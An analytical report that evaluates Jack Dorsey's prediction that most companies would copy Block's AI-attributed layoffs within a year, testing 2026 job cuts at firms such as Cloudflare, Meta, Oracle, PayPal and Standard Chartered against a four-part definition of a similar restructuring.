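# Jack Dorsey's prediction that most companies would follow Block's AI job cuts within a year

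## What Dorsey predicted and how it can be judged

Block is an American payments company with two main businesses. Square sells card readers, tills and the software behind them to shops and restaurants. Cash App is a phone app that some 59 million people a month use to send money, pay by card, bank or borrow. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, co-founded Block in 2009 and runs it under the job title "Block Head". On 26 February 2026 he announced that Block would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000, and he gave artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason. He also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

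Other executives were issuing similar warnings. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) mentions that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, had predicted widespread displacement of white-collar workers in a year to 18 months. Dorsey's forecast stood out because he had just acted on it at a company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American listed firms. The prediction year runs from 26 February 2026 to 26 February 2027. By 6 December 2026, 283 of its 365 days had passed, so any verdict at that point is interim.

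### The announcement and the reasoning behind it

Dorsey posted his note to staff on X, under the name jack, on the day of the cuts. He wrote that Block was not in trouble and that its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, and Block's preferred measure of growth) was still rising. He said AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", had made a new way of working possible. He chose one large cut over gradual cuts spread across months or years because, he wrote, repeated rounds wreck morale, focus and trust. Departing staff in the United States would get 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health care and $5,000. Some of those abroad entered consultation, the talks that many countries require before an employer can dismiss people. In a regulatory filing the same day, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, Block said it would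 cut more than 40% of its workforce and expected charges of $450 million to $500 million.

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey told shareholders that he expected "the majority of companies" to reach "the same conclusion" as Block and make "similar structural changes" within the next year. He repeated the sentence on that day's earnings call, in opening remarks that Block later published.

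Dorsey argued that companies no longer need to be organized as they were before AI. With the new tools, he said, a much smaller staff "can do more and do it better", and the tools improve faster every week. He thought most companies were "late" to see this, rather than Block being early. They would all have to face it, and he preferred to get there on his own terms than be forced into it. The forecast also served as a defence of the cut, because cutting first, with money in the bank, looks prudent if most companies are about to do the same.

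In *Jack Dorsey*, an interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in April 2026, Dorsey explained the February timing by pointing to a change in AI models in December 2025. He said that the models had previously been good at prototypes and new projects, but that month they became able to work with large, old codebases like Block's. His managers tried the tools over the holidays. When they came back, he asked whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting now, and they all said no.

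They then worked out, in stages, how few people could keep the service running, how few could keep Block in compliance with its regulators, and how few could do all that while still growing the company, meeting its commitments to investors and rebuilding it around AI. The last figure, with some buffer for mistakes, was roughly the 6,000. Going from idea to execution took less than three weeks, and Dorsey said they did make mistakes.

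Block gave investors less evidence than such a broad conclusion seems to need. Amrita Ahuja, its chief financial officer and chief operating officer, said on the call that finished code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September. That is a large gain, but a 40% increase would let a company ship the same amount of code with about 29% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.4), and it has no direct bearing on customer support, sales or compliance. Cutting more than 40% of staff across the whole company also required gains in other departments that Block did not quantify on the call, tools that would keep improving, or staff whom Block could have done without anyway. Ahuja was more careful than Dorsey, saying that some of the automation work was nearly complete, some was at an earlier stage, and the long-term effect would depend on "thoughtful implementation at scale".

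### What the sentence commits him to

Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about smaller teams with better tools and make similar structural changes. A company has to do both to count. A firm that dismisses a third of its staff because its sales have collapsed doesn't count, because it hasn't reached that conclusion. Nor does a firm whose managers agree with the whole letter but decide to wait, since it hasn't made the changes. The conclusion is harder to observe than the changes, because outsiders have only what executives announce or tell a survey.

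Dorsey did not define "structural" in the letter, but he gave a fuller account about five weeks later in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay written with Roelof Botha, a partner at Sequoia who sits on Block's board. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* argues that a manager can handle between three and eight people, so large organizations since the Roman army have stacked managers in layers, mainly to carry information up and down. Block's staff work remotely and leave a record of nearly everything, including code, designs, decisions and plans. An AI system can read those records and keep a current picture of the whole company, which any employee can consult. If that works, the company no longer needs people to relay the information. Block's plan was to eliminate the permanent layer of middle managers and reduce its jobs to three kinds: specialists who build or operate things, people who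 own a particular problem for a period (90 days, in the essay's example), and "player-coaches" who train others while doing the same work themselves.

Dorsey would not count the spread of AI tools alone as fulfilling his prediction. In the essay, he and Botha wrote that most companies give every employee a "copilot", an AI assistant for individual tasks, and leave the organization as it was. In the interview, Dorsey said, "I don't think this is a productivity thing." At Block, structural change meant a much smaller staff, fewer layers of management, and AI at the centre of the work.

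The coverage left out much of this. In the headline of Angelo's article, Dorsey predicts that "most companies will make similar cuts in the next year", although Angelo quotes the original wording further down. The subheading of Observer's *Jack Dorsey Recasts Block as an A.I.-First Company* (2026) is closer to that wording, with companies "restructuring around A.I.-powered productivity and flatter teams".

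The headline's change from "structural changes" to "cuts" affects what would count as fulfilling the prediction. If any job cut counts, the prediction is much easier to fulfil, because companies lay people off every year for reasons unrelated to AI. But a company that removes its middle management roles and moves those managers to other work would no longer count. Still, the headline was not a wild misreading. Dorsey opened the letter with the job cuts, and a "significantly smaller team" is part of the conclusion he expected others to reach, so a company that keeps all its people would hardly fit. His wording does allow for a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, though a year is a short time to shrink much that way.

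The deadline is the clearest part of the prediction, though it is unclear whether job cuts must be announced or completed by then. Employers may carry out announced cuts later, in part or not at all. Block's own cut was still partly a plan on 26 February, when some of its staff were only entering consultation, so it seems fair to count the cuts other companies announce by 26 February 2027.

Dorsey's later statements are less specific about timing. In the April interview, he said other companies would probably get to this realization "at some point". In the essay, he and Botha expected every company to face the question "eventually", and the new kind of organization to reshape business "over the coming years". Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that in August he was saying other businesses could replicate Block's strategy, a claim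 about what is possible, with no date. In October, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, Ahuja expected more companies to list AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) beside human teams on their organization charts. She had "already heard about a couple", which she took as a sign that Block was on the frontier. Listing agents on a chart is a narrower change than the whole restructuring, but even so, a couple of other companies by the eighth month is some way short of a majority. In these remarks, no one withdrew the February forecast or repeated its deadline.

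### Three readings of "majority"

Dorsey named no country, industry or size of company, and the answer depends heavily on which companies one has in mind.

Taken literally, "most companies" means more than half of all firms. The US Census Bureau counts a little over six million firms with employees in the United States, so more than three million of them would have to restructure within the year. Nearly nine in ten have fewer than 20 employees, and the prediction barely makes sense for most of these. A dental practice with eight staff, for example, has no middle management to remove and cannot become much smaller or flatter. Dorsey seems to recognize this, because when the interviewer asked him what the head of a 100-person company should do, he assumed that such a company would already have no more than two or three layers. If the forecast covers all firms, it was close to impossible from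 the start, and there is little to learn from refuting it.

A more sensible reading is that Dorsey meant more than half of large listed companies. He was writing to the shareholders of one. Large companies have the layers he wants to remove, and in the interview he linked his fear of being forced to act to Block's being a public company. Listed companies also have to report on their staff and results, so outsiders can check the prediction. If the S&P 500 stands for the group, at least 251 companies would have to do what Block did within a year, or nearly five a week. That is a very demanding target, but a company could in principle help to meet it, and this reading keeps the word "majority".

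On the loose reading, Dorsey meant only that cuts like Block's would become common. People often say "most" when they mean "many", and competition could produce such a trend. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Angelo that once a few companies start, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit". But "common" is not a specific number, and a forecast that a dozen examples can confirm is not very useful. A meaningful version would require similar cuts well beyond technology companies, and enough of them to be visible in national job figures.

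The large-company reading best fits the text and its context. The loose reading is still useful because companies could move in the direction Dorsey predicted even if most don't make similar cuts.

Whichever group one chooses, it was far from the change Dorsey predicted. Angelo cites a 2025 report by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly two-thirds of firms had yet to use AI at scale. That fits Dorsey's remark that most companies were late, but it also makes a one-year deadline harder to believe, since a company has to get the tools working before it can reorganize around them.

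### A four-part test of "similar"

Hardly any company will copy Block exactly, so "similar" needs a definition that can be tested against other cases. Four features together set Block's cut apart from an ordinary layoff.

| Part of the test | A company passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Size | it cuts more than a fifth of its staff within the prediction year, in one round or several |
| Growth | its sales or gross profit were rising when it made the cut |
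| Attribution | it publicly names AI or automation as a reason |
| Layers | it removes levels of management, or announces a plan to do so |

The threshold of a fifth is a judgement, though Dorsey's own remarks support it. In the interview he said he wanted to avoid cutting 10% or 20% every year, which he called "soul-crushing", so he was contrasting Block's cut with rounds of about that size. The threshold is also lenient, since a fifth is only about half of what Block cut. Several rounds in the same year can be added together to reach it, because Dorsey granted in his note that a slow reduction leads "toward the same outcome".

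The test requires a company to be growing because one with falling sales has a reason to cut jobs whether or not AI exists. A layoff counts as AI-attributed if the employer publicly names AI or automation as a reason, whether or not AI was the real cause. Some employers name AI when they are cutting mainly for other reasons, such as weak sales, which critics call AI washing. The growth requirement excludes only some of these cases.

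Cuts from around the time of the announcement show why one or two of these features are not enough. Axios' *Mass layoffs* lists several. EBay announced on the same day as Block that it would cut about 800 roles, or 6% of its staff, which is too small a share to qualify. Pinterest had said in January that it would lay off less than 15% and, like Block, that it was moving resources to AI. Its cut meets the attribution requirement but is also too small. Companies were already removing managers before Dorsey wrote his letter, so if he meant only flatter organizations, he was describing an existing trend. An April article in Fortune (2026) describes how Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 to "remove organizational layers", and how Meta's AI team had reached 50 employees per manager after several years of cuts to middle management. Amazon gave bureaucracy as its reason for that round.

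Block itself passes on size without difficulty. Dorsey's "nearly half" rounds up a little; the filing has "more than 40%", and Axios about 40%.

It also passes on growth. Gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% on a year earlier, and Block raised its 2026 forecast to $12.2 billion, 18% more than in 2025. Of the $561 million that Block added to its quarterly gross profit over the year, $384 million, or about two-thirds, came from the category it calls Financial Solutions. Block credits that category's faster growth to consumer lending in Cash App. Square's gross profit grew by 7%. These figures show that Block was healthy when it made the cuts, but they are not evidence that AI was the reason.

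Dorsey explicitly attributed Block's cut to AI, which makes it a clear case of an AI-attributed layoff, since the test is the reason an employer gives in public. Other explanations were available even then. The filing doesn't mention AI in the plan's stated purpose, which is to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). On 7 February, less than three weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce, or roughly a thousand people, might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. Dorsey also acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. These explanations don't change how the layoff is classified, but they do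 matter for judging whether Block had really found something that other companies were about to find too.

Block's own case is weakest on management layers. Dorsey wrote of "flatter teams" in February, but in the April interview he said there were still probably five levels between him and the employee furthest away. He wanted two or three by the end of the year and, ideally, none, with all 6,000 people reporting to him. Block had already set a limit of four layers below him before the cut, so by his account the company was no flatter in April than that limit had called for. He and Botha described the transition as in its "early stages". Block passes this part of the test because it plans to remove layers, so the test has to accept announced plans from other companies too.

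## Software and internet companies that cut staff and cited AI

Software companies should be among the first to fulfil Dorsey's prediction, because they employ many programmers and the main productivity figure Block gave its investors was finished code per engineer. In the nine months after 26 February 2026, several software companies cut staff and cited AI as a reason. The largest cut described below was about a fifth of the company's staff, half the share that Block cut.

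The executives also meant different things when they cited AI. Some said it now did work that employees used to do. Others said they needed people with different skills, or needed to spend salary money on AI instead. All three explanations count as attribution in the four-part test, but only the first clearly matches Dorsey's conclusion. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres may not believe that a smaller team can do more.

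### Atlassian, Freshworks, Cloudflare and Oracle

Atlassian, the Australian maker of the project-tracking tool Jira, announced its cut on 11 March, 13 days after Block. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff in a memo that about 1,600 of them, or roughly 10%, would lose their jobs (Atlassian, 2026). He said the company was doing this to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to reach steady profits sooner. He denied that Atlassian's approach was to replace people with AI, but conceded that AI changes which skills the company needs and how many people it needs in some areas. Graduates were among the people he tried to keep, which suggests that AI had not simply taken over the junior work.

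Atlassian was growing at the time, with cloud revenue up by more than 25% in the latest quarter. Cannon-Brookes had earlier said that it would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. He argued that creating technology is "not output-bound", which seems to mean that a software company always has more it could build. If so, engineers who work faster will produce more software, and the company has no reason to shrink. Dorsey's forecast depends on most companies deciding instead that faster work lets them employ fewer people. The March cut doesn't show which view is right, because a company can shrink this year and still be larger in five years. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also mentions an industry-wide slowdown since the pandemic, which would be a reason to cut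 with or without AI.

Freshworks, which sells software for customer service and IT support, announced on 5 May that it would cut about 500 jobs, or 11% of its staff. Quarterly revenue had risen 16% to $228.6 million, according to Outlook Business' *Freshworks To Cut 500 Jobs Globally in Fresh Restructuring Push*. Dennis Woodside, the chief executive, said that AI wrote over half of the company's code and that automation had reduced "rote work that technology can take care of", according to Quartz (2026). He told Reuters that AI was only part of the reason for the cuts. Rooprai reported that he also expected to save money by merging sales teams and removing layers of management, and planned to spend the savings on the IT-support software division.

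Freshworks' restructuring looks a lot like Block's, except in size. Like Block, it was growing, cited AI and flattened its management, but the share of its staff that it cut was only about a quarter as large.

Cloudflare's cut most closely resembles Block's. The company runs a network that speeds up websites and protects them from attack. In May it cut more than 1,100 jobs, about 20% of its staff, after a quarter in which revenue grew 34%. *Building for the future*, an email to staff that founders Prince and Zatlyn also published, reported that the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that employees were running thousands of AI agent sessions a day. These figures measure how much employees used the tools, and the founders gave no figure for how much more work got done. They called the cut "not a cost-cutting exercise". They wanted to do it only once because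 repeated smaller cuts would leave employees uncertain for longer, almost the same reason Dorsey had given in February.

Later that month, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described in The Wall Street Journal which employees had lost their jobs. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) summarizes his article. Most of them were what Prince called "measurers", meaning middle managers and staff in finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He kept the "builders", such as engineers, and thought "sellers" were relatively safe too. He argued that AI can now measure an organization in more detail than its best employees could, and he thought other companies should act on this as well. Dorsey and Botha had made a similar argument about managers who pass information up and down. Block's figure, however, was about engineers, whom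 Prince chose to keep. The two companies agree that AI allows a large cut but seem to disagree about whose work it replaces.

Prince and Dorsey may also disagree about whether the company should end up smaller. Prince said he was changing the kind of work people did and was not aiming to reduce headcount. Cloudflare had a record number of open positions in "areas that drive growth". If it fills them, it could return to nearly its old size with fewer managers and more engineers and salespeople. That would change the company's structure without producing the "significantly smaller team" that Dorsey had in mind.

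Oracle, the database and cloud company, lost far more people than the other three, but much of the decline may fall outside the prediction year. Its workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000, or 13%, in the twelve months to 31 May 2026, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Nine of those months came before Dorsey's letter, though some of the largest dismissals came after it. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* mentions reports from March that between 10,000 and 30,000 people had received an email telling them it was their last day. The drop of 21,000 is a net change, so Oracle may have dismissed more people than that and hired others.

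In its annual report, Oracle told investors that adopting AI had already led to job cuts and might lead to more. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) calls this the most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale. But Oracle also gave other reasons for cuts, including changes in management and products, poor performance, acquisitions and shifts in strategy, and The American Bazaar (2026) says AI was a cause only "in part". Oracle did not break the total down by cause, so AI could account for most of the 21,000 job cuts or very few.

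Oracle was also short of cash. It spent $55.7 billion on data centres during the year, and its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was minus $23.7 billion. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* reports that the company presented the cuts as moving money from older operations into cloud and AI. If each job cost $150,000 a year, cutting 21,000 jobs would save about $3 billion a year, a small part of what Oracle spent on data centres.

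Neither Cannon-Brookes nor Cloudflare's founders mentioned Block in their memos, so there is little evidence in them that Block's example caused the later cuts. This does not count against Dorsey, because he predicted that companies would reach the same conclusion without saying they would get it from him.

### Meta's cancelled second wave

Meta planned a restructuring much closer to Block's, then dropped most of it. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), traces the plan to a meeting of Zuckerberg and his senior managers in January, a month before Dorsey's letter. Under the plan, which they called Project OT for "Organisation Transformation", AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise the agents. In planning exercises, executives considered shrinking many teams by as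 much as 60%. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to be at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut around 25% of its staff. Meta planned to make the cuts in two waves, in May and November.

Zuckerberg halted planning for the November wave of layoffs late on 19 May, hours before the first. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, and that same week it moved 7,000 others into AI roles (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*). Meta later confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the company described the deeper cuts as scenarios.

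Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending on AI. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) describes the May cut as a way to offset that spending. The agents were also disappointing. In an internal post, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reported that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year. The number of new or upgraded features that reached users had risen only 36%, TechSpot reported, citing Reuters.

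If a team loses 60% of its people, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much to keep the team's output steady (1/0.4 = 2.5). Meta had passed that level in code changes but was far below it in features. The comparison is rough, because features differ in size and many of Meta's staff don't build them. Still, it is a reason to be careful with Block's claim of 40% more finished code per engineer and Woodside's remark that AI writes over half of Freshworks' code, since neither measures how much more customers got.

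Meta's case partly supports Dorsey's prediction. Meta had independently reached a similar conclusion before he published his. But he also predicted that companies would act on it, and Meta carried out only the smaller part of its plan.

In June, Zuckerberg told employees that Meta had made "mistakes" in reshaping its workforce around AI and that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). Meta had laid off 8,000 people three weeks earlier, so this was not a refusal to cut jobs. His statement also covers only 2026, and the year covered by Dorsey's prediction ends almost two months later.

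### Microsoft and the cuts from July onwards

Microsoft has hardly shrunk, though it appears in most lists of technology layoffs. On the day of its July cut, Coleman, the company's head of personnel, told staff in *The latest in our company transformation* that Microsoft was eliminating about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its workforce. She said the purpose was to focus people and investment on the company's priorities in "a fast-changing industry". Many of the jobs were in the Xbox video-game business, according to Chapman (2026) in *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts*.

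In the October offer in Chapman's headline, Microsoft invited 60,000 employees, about 27% of its staff, to leave with a payment. A spokesperson told John (2026), in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*, that the company expected under 5% of them, fewer than 3,000 people, to accept. Microsoft would have passed the size test if all 60,000 had left. A retirement offer in the spring went to about 8,700 employees, and roughly 30% accepted. Together with the July cut, that makes a little over 10,000 departures in the year, less than 5% of Microsoft's 223,000 staff.

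Microsoft also kept hiring. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that the company grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to 228,000 in 2024, and still had close to 220,000 after announcing some 20,000 layoffs since then. A company that replaces most of the people it lays off may be changing its mix of skills, as Atlassian said it was, but it isn't becoming the smaller company that Dorsey described.

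Google started offering voluntary exit packages to employees in several countries in November. In *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs*, McIntyre (2026) wonders whether the exits will stay voluntary and notes that observers disagree about whether AI's efficiency or its cost is causing the wave of departures.

The July cut at monday.com, which makes project-management software, is a stronger possible example of what Dorsey predicted. The company said it would cut about 620 jobs, or 20% of its staff. According to O'Sullivan's (2024) list, *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, which she has kept up to date, managers denied that they were directly replacing people with AI or trying to save money. They said software companies had to operate differently because AI was changing the industry. Dorsey had described Block's restructuring in similar terms. O'Sullivan also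 lists Uber, which cut 10% of its customer-service department and cited a wish to "embrace artificial intelligence" as a reason.

Other companies were cutting staff at the same time. *Laid Off in 2026* (IBTimes UK, 2026) lists layoffs at Zillow and Etsy in August, and *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) adds eBay, Netflix and Electronic Arts in October. These are all technology layoffs, but they count towards the prediction only if the company cited AI and meets the rest of the test.

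### How the companies score

The table lists the cuts by size where the figures make that possible. "Unclear" means there is too little information to score the company either way.

| Company | When (2026) | Cut | Part given to AI | Size | Growth | Attribution | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | May | Over 1,100 (about 20%) | Does the work of "measurers" | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Probably |
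| monday.com | July | About 620 (20%) | Changes how software companies must operate | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Oracle | Year to 31 May | About 21,000 (13%) | One cause of job cuts among several | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Freshworks | May | About 500 (11%) | Writes code and does routine work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atlassian | March | About 1,600 (10%) | Needs money and different skills | No | Yes | Yes | No |
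| Meta | May | About 8,000 (10%) | Needs money; was meant to take over daily work | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Microsoft | July | About 4,800 (2.1%) | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uber | July | 10% of customer service | Something to "embrace" | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Google | November | Voluntary exits | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

No company in the table made a cut close to Block's 40%, and none clearly passes all four parts of the test. Cloudflare comes closest to passing. Angelo gives its cut as 20%, though 1,100 of 5,000 employees would be 22%, so it is roughly at the one-fifth threshold. It arguably meets the part on layers because the cut fell most heavily on middle managers, but a company can dismiss managers without removing a level of management.

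The threshold was a judgement. If a cut of 10% were enough, Freshworks would pass and Cloudflare probably would too. Oracle, monday.com and Meta could also pass if they turned out to be removing levels of management, though Oracle would also need enough of its cuts to fall after February. Atlassian would still fail, because Cannon-Brookes announced a reorganization but no plan to remove levels. At most five companies would therefore meet this looser test, even though AI tools are further along in this industry than in any other.

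### Cuts from before the prediction

The table omits two of the best-known AI layoffs because they came too early. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, after cutting 14,000 in late 2025. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025) counts both rounds as AI-related. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, cut about 4,000 customer-support jobs in 2025. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, explained, "I need less heads."

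Dorsey was forecasting what companies would do over the following year, so earlier cuts don't count towards his prediction. A more generous reading is that most companies would have made the change by February 2027, including those that made it before his forecast. Even on that reading, the cuts at Amazon and Salesforce wouldn't count, because each company cut far less than a fifth of its staff.

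Large technology companies were already cutting thousands of jobs and citing AI before Dorsey wrote to his shareholders, so similar announcements after February would suggest only that the trend continued. To support his forecast, the later cuts would have to be deeper or come from many more companies. Salesforce's next cut met neither condition. It eliminated another 133 jobs in California and Washington in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026).

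Planning for even some of the cuts made in the year after Dorsey's prediction began before it. Meta's managers made their plan in January, and Atlassian is unlikely to have organized 1,600 redundancies in the 13 days after the prediction, though Block itself went from idea to execution in less than three weeks.

### What announcements can show

Dorsey's prediction was about most companies, but a list of layoffs includes only those that made cuts. By the start of October, Duarte had found 37 companies with AI-related layoffs in 2026. Some announced them in January and February, and some are outside the United States. Even if all 37 were in the S&P 500 and had passed the full test, they would make up about 7% of the index, and a majority would require 251 companies. The remaining companies did not necessarily reject Dorsey's conclusion, since some may have been planning cuts and others may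 have agreed with him but decided to wait.

A company can also shrink without announcing anything, by not replacing people who leave, and lists of layoffs don't include these reductions. Even the size of a layoff can stay uncertain for months. In March, outsiders could say only that Oracle had dismissed between 10,000 and 30,000 people, and they didn't learn how far its workforce had fallen until the annual report came out in June.

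Announcements can also make job losses look larger than they are. Gonzales warns that the running total of technology layoffs he cites includes planned reductions, so it is not a count of people who have left. Readers could easily mistake Microsoft's 60,000 offers for 60,000 lost jobs, although the company expected at least 57,000 of those people to stay. McIntyre wrote that Zuckerberg had planned to cut 45,000 people, 60% of Meta's workforce, but Reuters had reported that executives explored cuts of up to 60% in many teams.

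Counting the companies that cited AI is no easier. Elastic, a search-software company, announced a reorganization in 2026, and the legal notice under *CEO Ash Kulkarni's organizational announcement to Elastic employees* refers to "the impact of advances in AI and automation". People compiling a list might disagree about whether that names AI as a reason or is just standard wording for investors.

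Announcements are fairly good evidence of very large cuts, though. A big listed company can't easily dismiss 40% of its staff in secret, since employees talk, many governments require advance notice of mass layoffs, and investors expect an explanation. If dozens of such companies had copied Block by early December, reporters would almost certainly have noticed. Smaller cuts and attrition will be easier to judge once companies publish their end-of-2026 headcounts. Most large American companies whose financial year ends in December must file their annual reports by about 1 March 2027, within days of Dorsey's deadline.

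## Crypto, payments, banking, insurance and consumer goods companies

Dorsey's forecast could come true only if banks, insurers, manufacturers and many other companies outside software also reorganized around AI. Some of them cited AI when they announced job cuts in 2026. Most of these companies planned to cut a much smaller share of their staff than Block had, and several gave themselves until 2030 to finish.

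### Coinbase, PayPal and Intuit

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, reorganized in much the way Dorsey had described. On 5 May it announced it would lay off 14% of its staff, about 680 people, according to The Block's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026). (The Block is a news site unrelated to Dorsey's company.) Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, gave two reasons. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* points out that his memo to staff began with the volatile crypto market. Fortune (2026) treats the downturn as a partial cause and describes the main aim as a flatter, faster-working company with AI at the forefront.

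Armstrong wanted to remove "pure managers" and rely on "player-coaches", who oversee a team while doing strong work of their own. Dorsey and Botha had used "player-coach" about a month earlier, but the term is common in sport and management, so Armstrong may not have taken it from them. He also planned small "AI-native pods". Some might take Dorsey's idea of a small team with better tools to its extreme, with one person directing AI agents and covering the work of an engineer, a designer and a product manager.

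As a share of staff, Coinbase's cut was about a third the size of Block's. It also came in a falling market, when an exchange has reason to save money anyway. Axios found no sign that Coinbase had given investors concrete figures on AI and productivity before the announcement.

PayPal competes directly with Block, since its Venmo app does much the same job as Cash App. News of its planned job cuts came out on the same day as Coinbase's. PayPal intended to cut about 20% of its staff over two to three years, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Crowdfund Insider's *PayPal's Job Cuts Highlight Fintech's Cost-Cutting Efforts but Recent Recalls Raise Questions* (2026). That would be about 4,760 of the roughly 23,800 employees it had at the end of 2025. PayPal said it expected to save roughly $1.5 billion over the same period, according to Fox Business' *PayPal eyes 20% job cuts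 as profit falls, outlook weakens*.

Enrique Lores, PayPal's new chief executive, told investors that the company would first remove duplicated work and layers of management, and then bring AI and automation into all its operations, LatestLY reported. Because AI comes second, PayPal could complete the first stage even if the tools proved disappointing. Lores also had a struggling company to turn round. PayPal announced his appointment on 3 February, according to Roberts (2026) in *PayPal dumps CEO in surprise shake-up, poaches HP's top exec as replacement*. That was three weeks before Dorsey's letter, and new chief executives of struggling companies often cut costs regardless of technology.

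PayPal's revenue rose 7% in the first quarter, to $8.35 billion, so it meets the growth part of the four-part test. But its net income fell from $1.29 billion to $1.11 billion, and it expected adjusted earnings to drop about 9% in the following quarter. PayPal therefore had a financial reason to cut jobs despite rising sales, while Block had been in a much stronger position.

Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the bookkeeping program QuickBooks, serves many of the same small businesses as Square. In May it announced that it would cut about 3,000 jobs, or 17% of its staff. Reuters' *Factbox*, a table of AI-linked layoffs between October 2025 and 21 May 2026, lists the reasons as streamlining and an increased focus on AI. Intuit cut a larger share of its staff than Coinbase did, but less than half the share that Block cut. It did not spread the cut over several years, as PayPal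 did.

### Standard Chartered and HSBC

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, set out the clearest plan of any bank to replace staff with technology. On 19 May it told investors in Hong Kong that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. These are support jobs in departments such as human resources, risk and compliance. The bank had 52,271 people in such roles at the end of 2025, according to Retail Banker International, which puts the cut at over 7,800 positions. Bill Winters, the chief executive, expected the cuts to affect the bank's whole network, including large offices in Bengaluru, Shenzhen and Warsaw.

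The bank employs about 80,000 people, according to the Miami Herald, so 7,800 jobs would be just under 10% of its staff. It did not propose similar cuts among the bankers who deal with clients.

Winters denied that the bank was cutting costs, saying it was "replacing, in some cases, lower-value human capital" with the money it was investing. He also denied that there would be job losses, and spoke of "job role reductions" in favour of machines. Human Resources Director's *Standard Chartered's 'lower-value human capital' language is part of a troubling trend* describes the backlash to the "human capital" remark. The Next Web (2026) reported that British banking unions and regulators in Hong Kong and Singapore were taking a closer interest in how large banks use AI to change their workforces.

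Winters then wrote to his staff, acknowledging that the media coverage of his comments might have worried them and telling them that the bank would keep changing its workforce, according to Fintech News Singapore.

The awkward phrase is useful evidence for Dorsey's forecast because Winters, unlike the software executives who were cutting jobs to pay for AI, said that technology would take over some of the work. The bank also wanted to raise its profitability and its income per employee, according to City AM's *Standard Chartered bets on AI as it cuts 'lower value human capital'*. That aim is compatible with Dorsey's, since he also expected a smaller company to produce more per person.

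HSBC may have been considering larger cuts. Reuters lists 20,000 jobs at the bank, about 10% of its workforce, under March 2026, but describes the bank as "weighing" deep cuts, and HSBC had not announced a layoff. The entry is at the top of the table, above the 16,000 corporate job cuts that Amazon announced in January. A total of the column would therefore include 20,000 jobs that HSBC had not decided to cut.

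The same table lists three more banks, all of which announced job cuts in February. Mizuho in Japan planned to cut up to 5,000 jobs over ten years, SEB in Sweden up to 2,100 by the end of 2027, and Danske Bank in Denmark 420. Dorsey published his letter on February 26, so these banks almost certainly made their plans without his example.

### Attrition, offshoring and the American banks

Mizuho's plan averages 500 job cuts a year, which a large bank could probably achieve by not replacing some of the people who retire or resign. This avoids redundancy payments and much of the publicity that Winters attracted. It also makes the effect of AI harder to see, because the bank doesn't have to give a reason for leaving a job unfilled.

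No large American bank appears in Reuters' table, but this is only weak evidence that AI wasn't shrinking their workforces. The table also omits Coinbase and PayPal, whose plans had been public for two weeks, and it covers layoffs, so it would not include a bank that relied on attrition.

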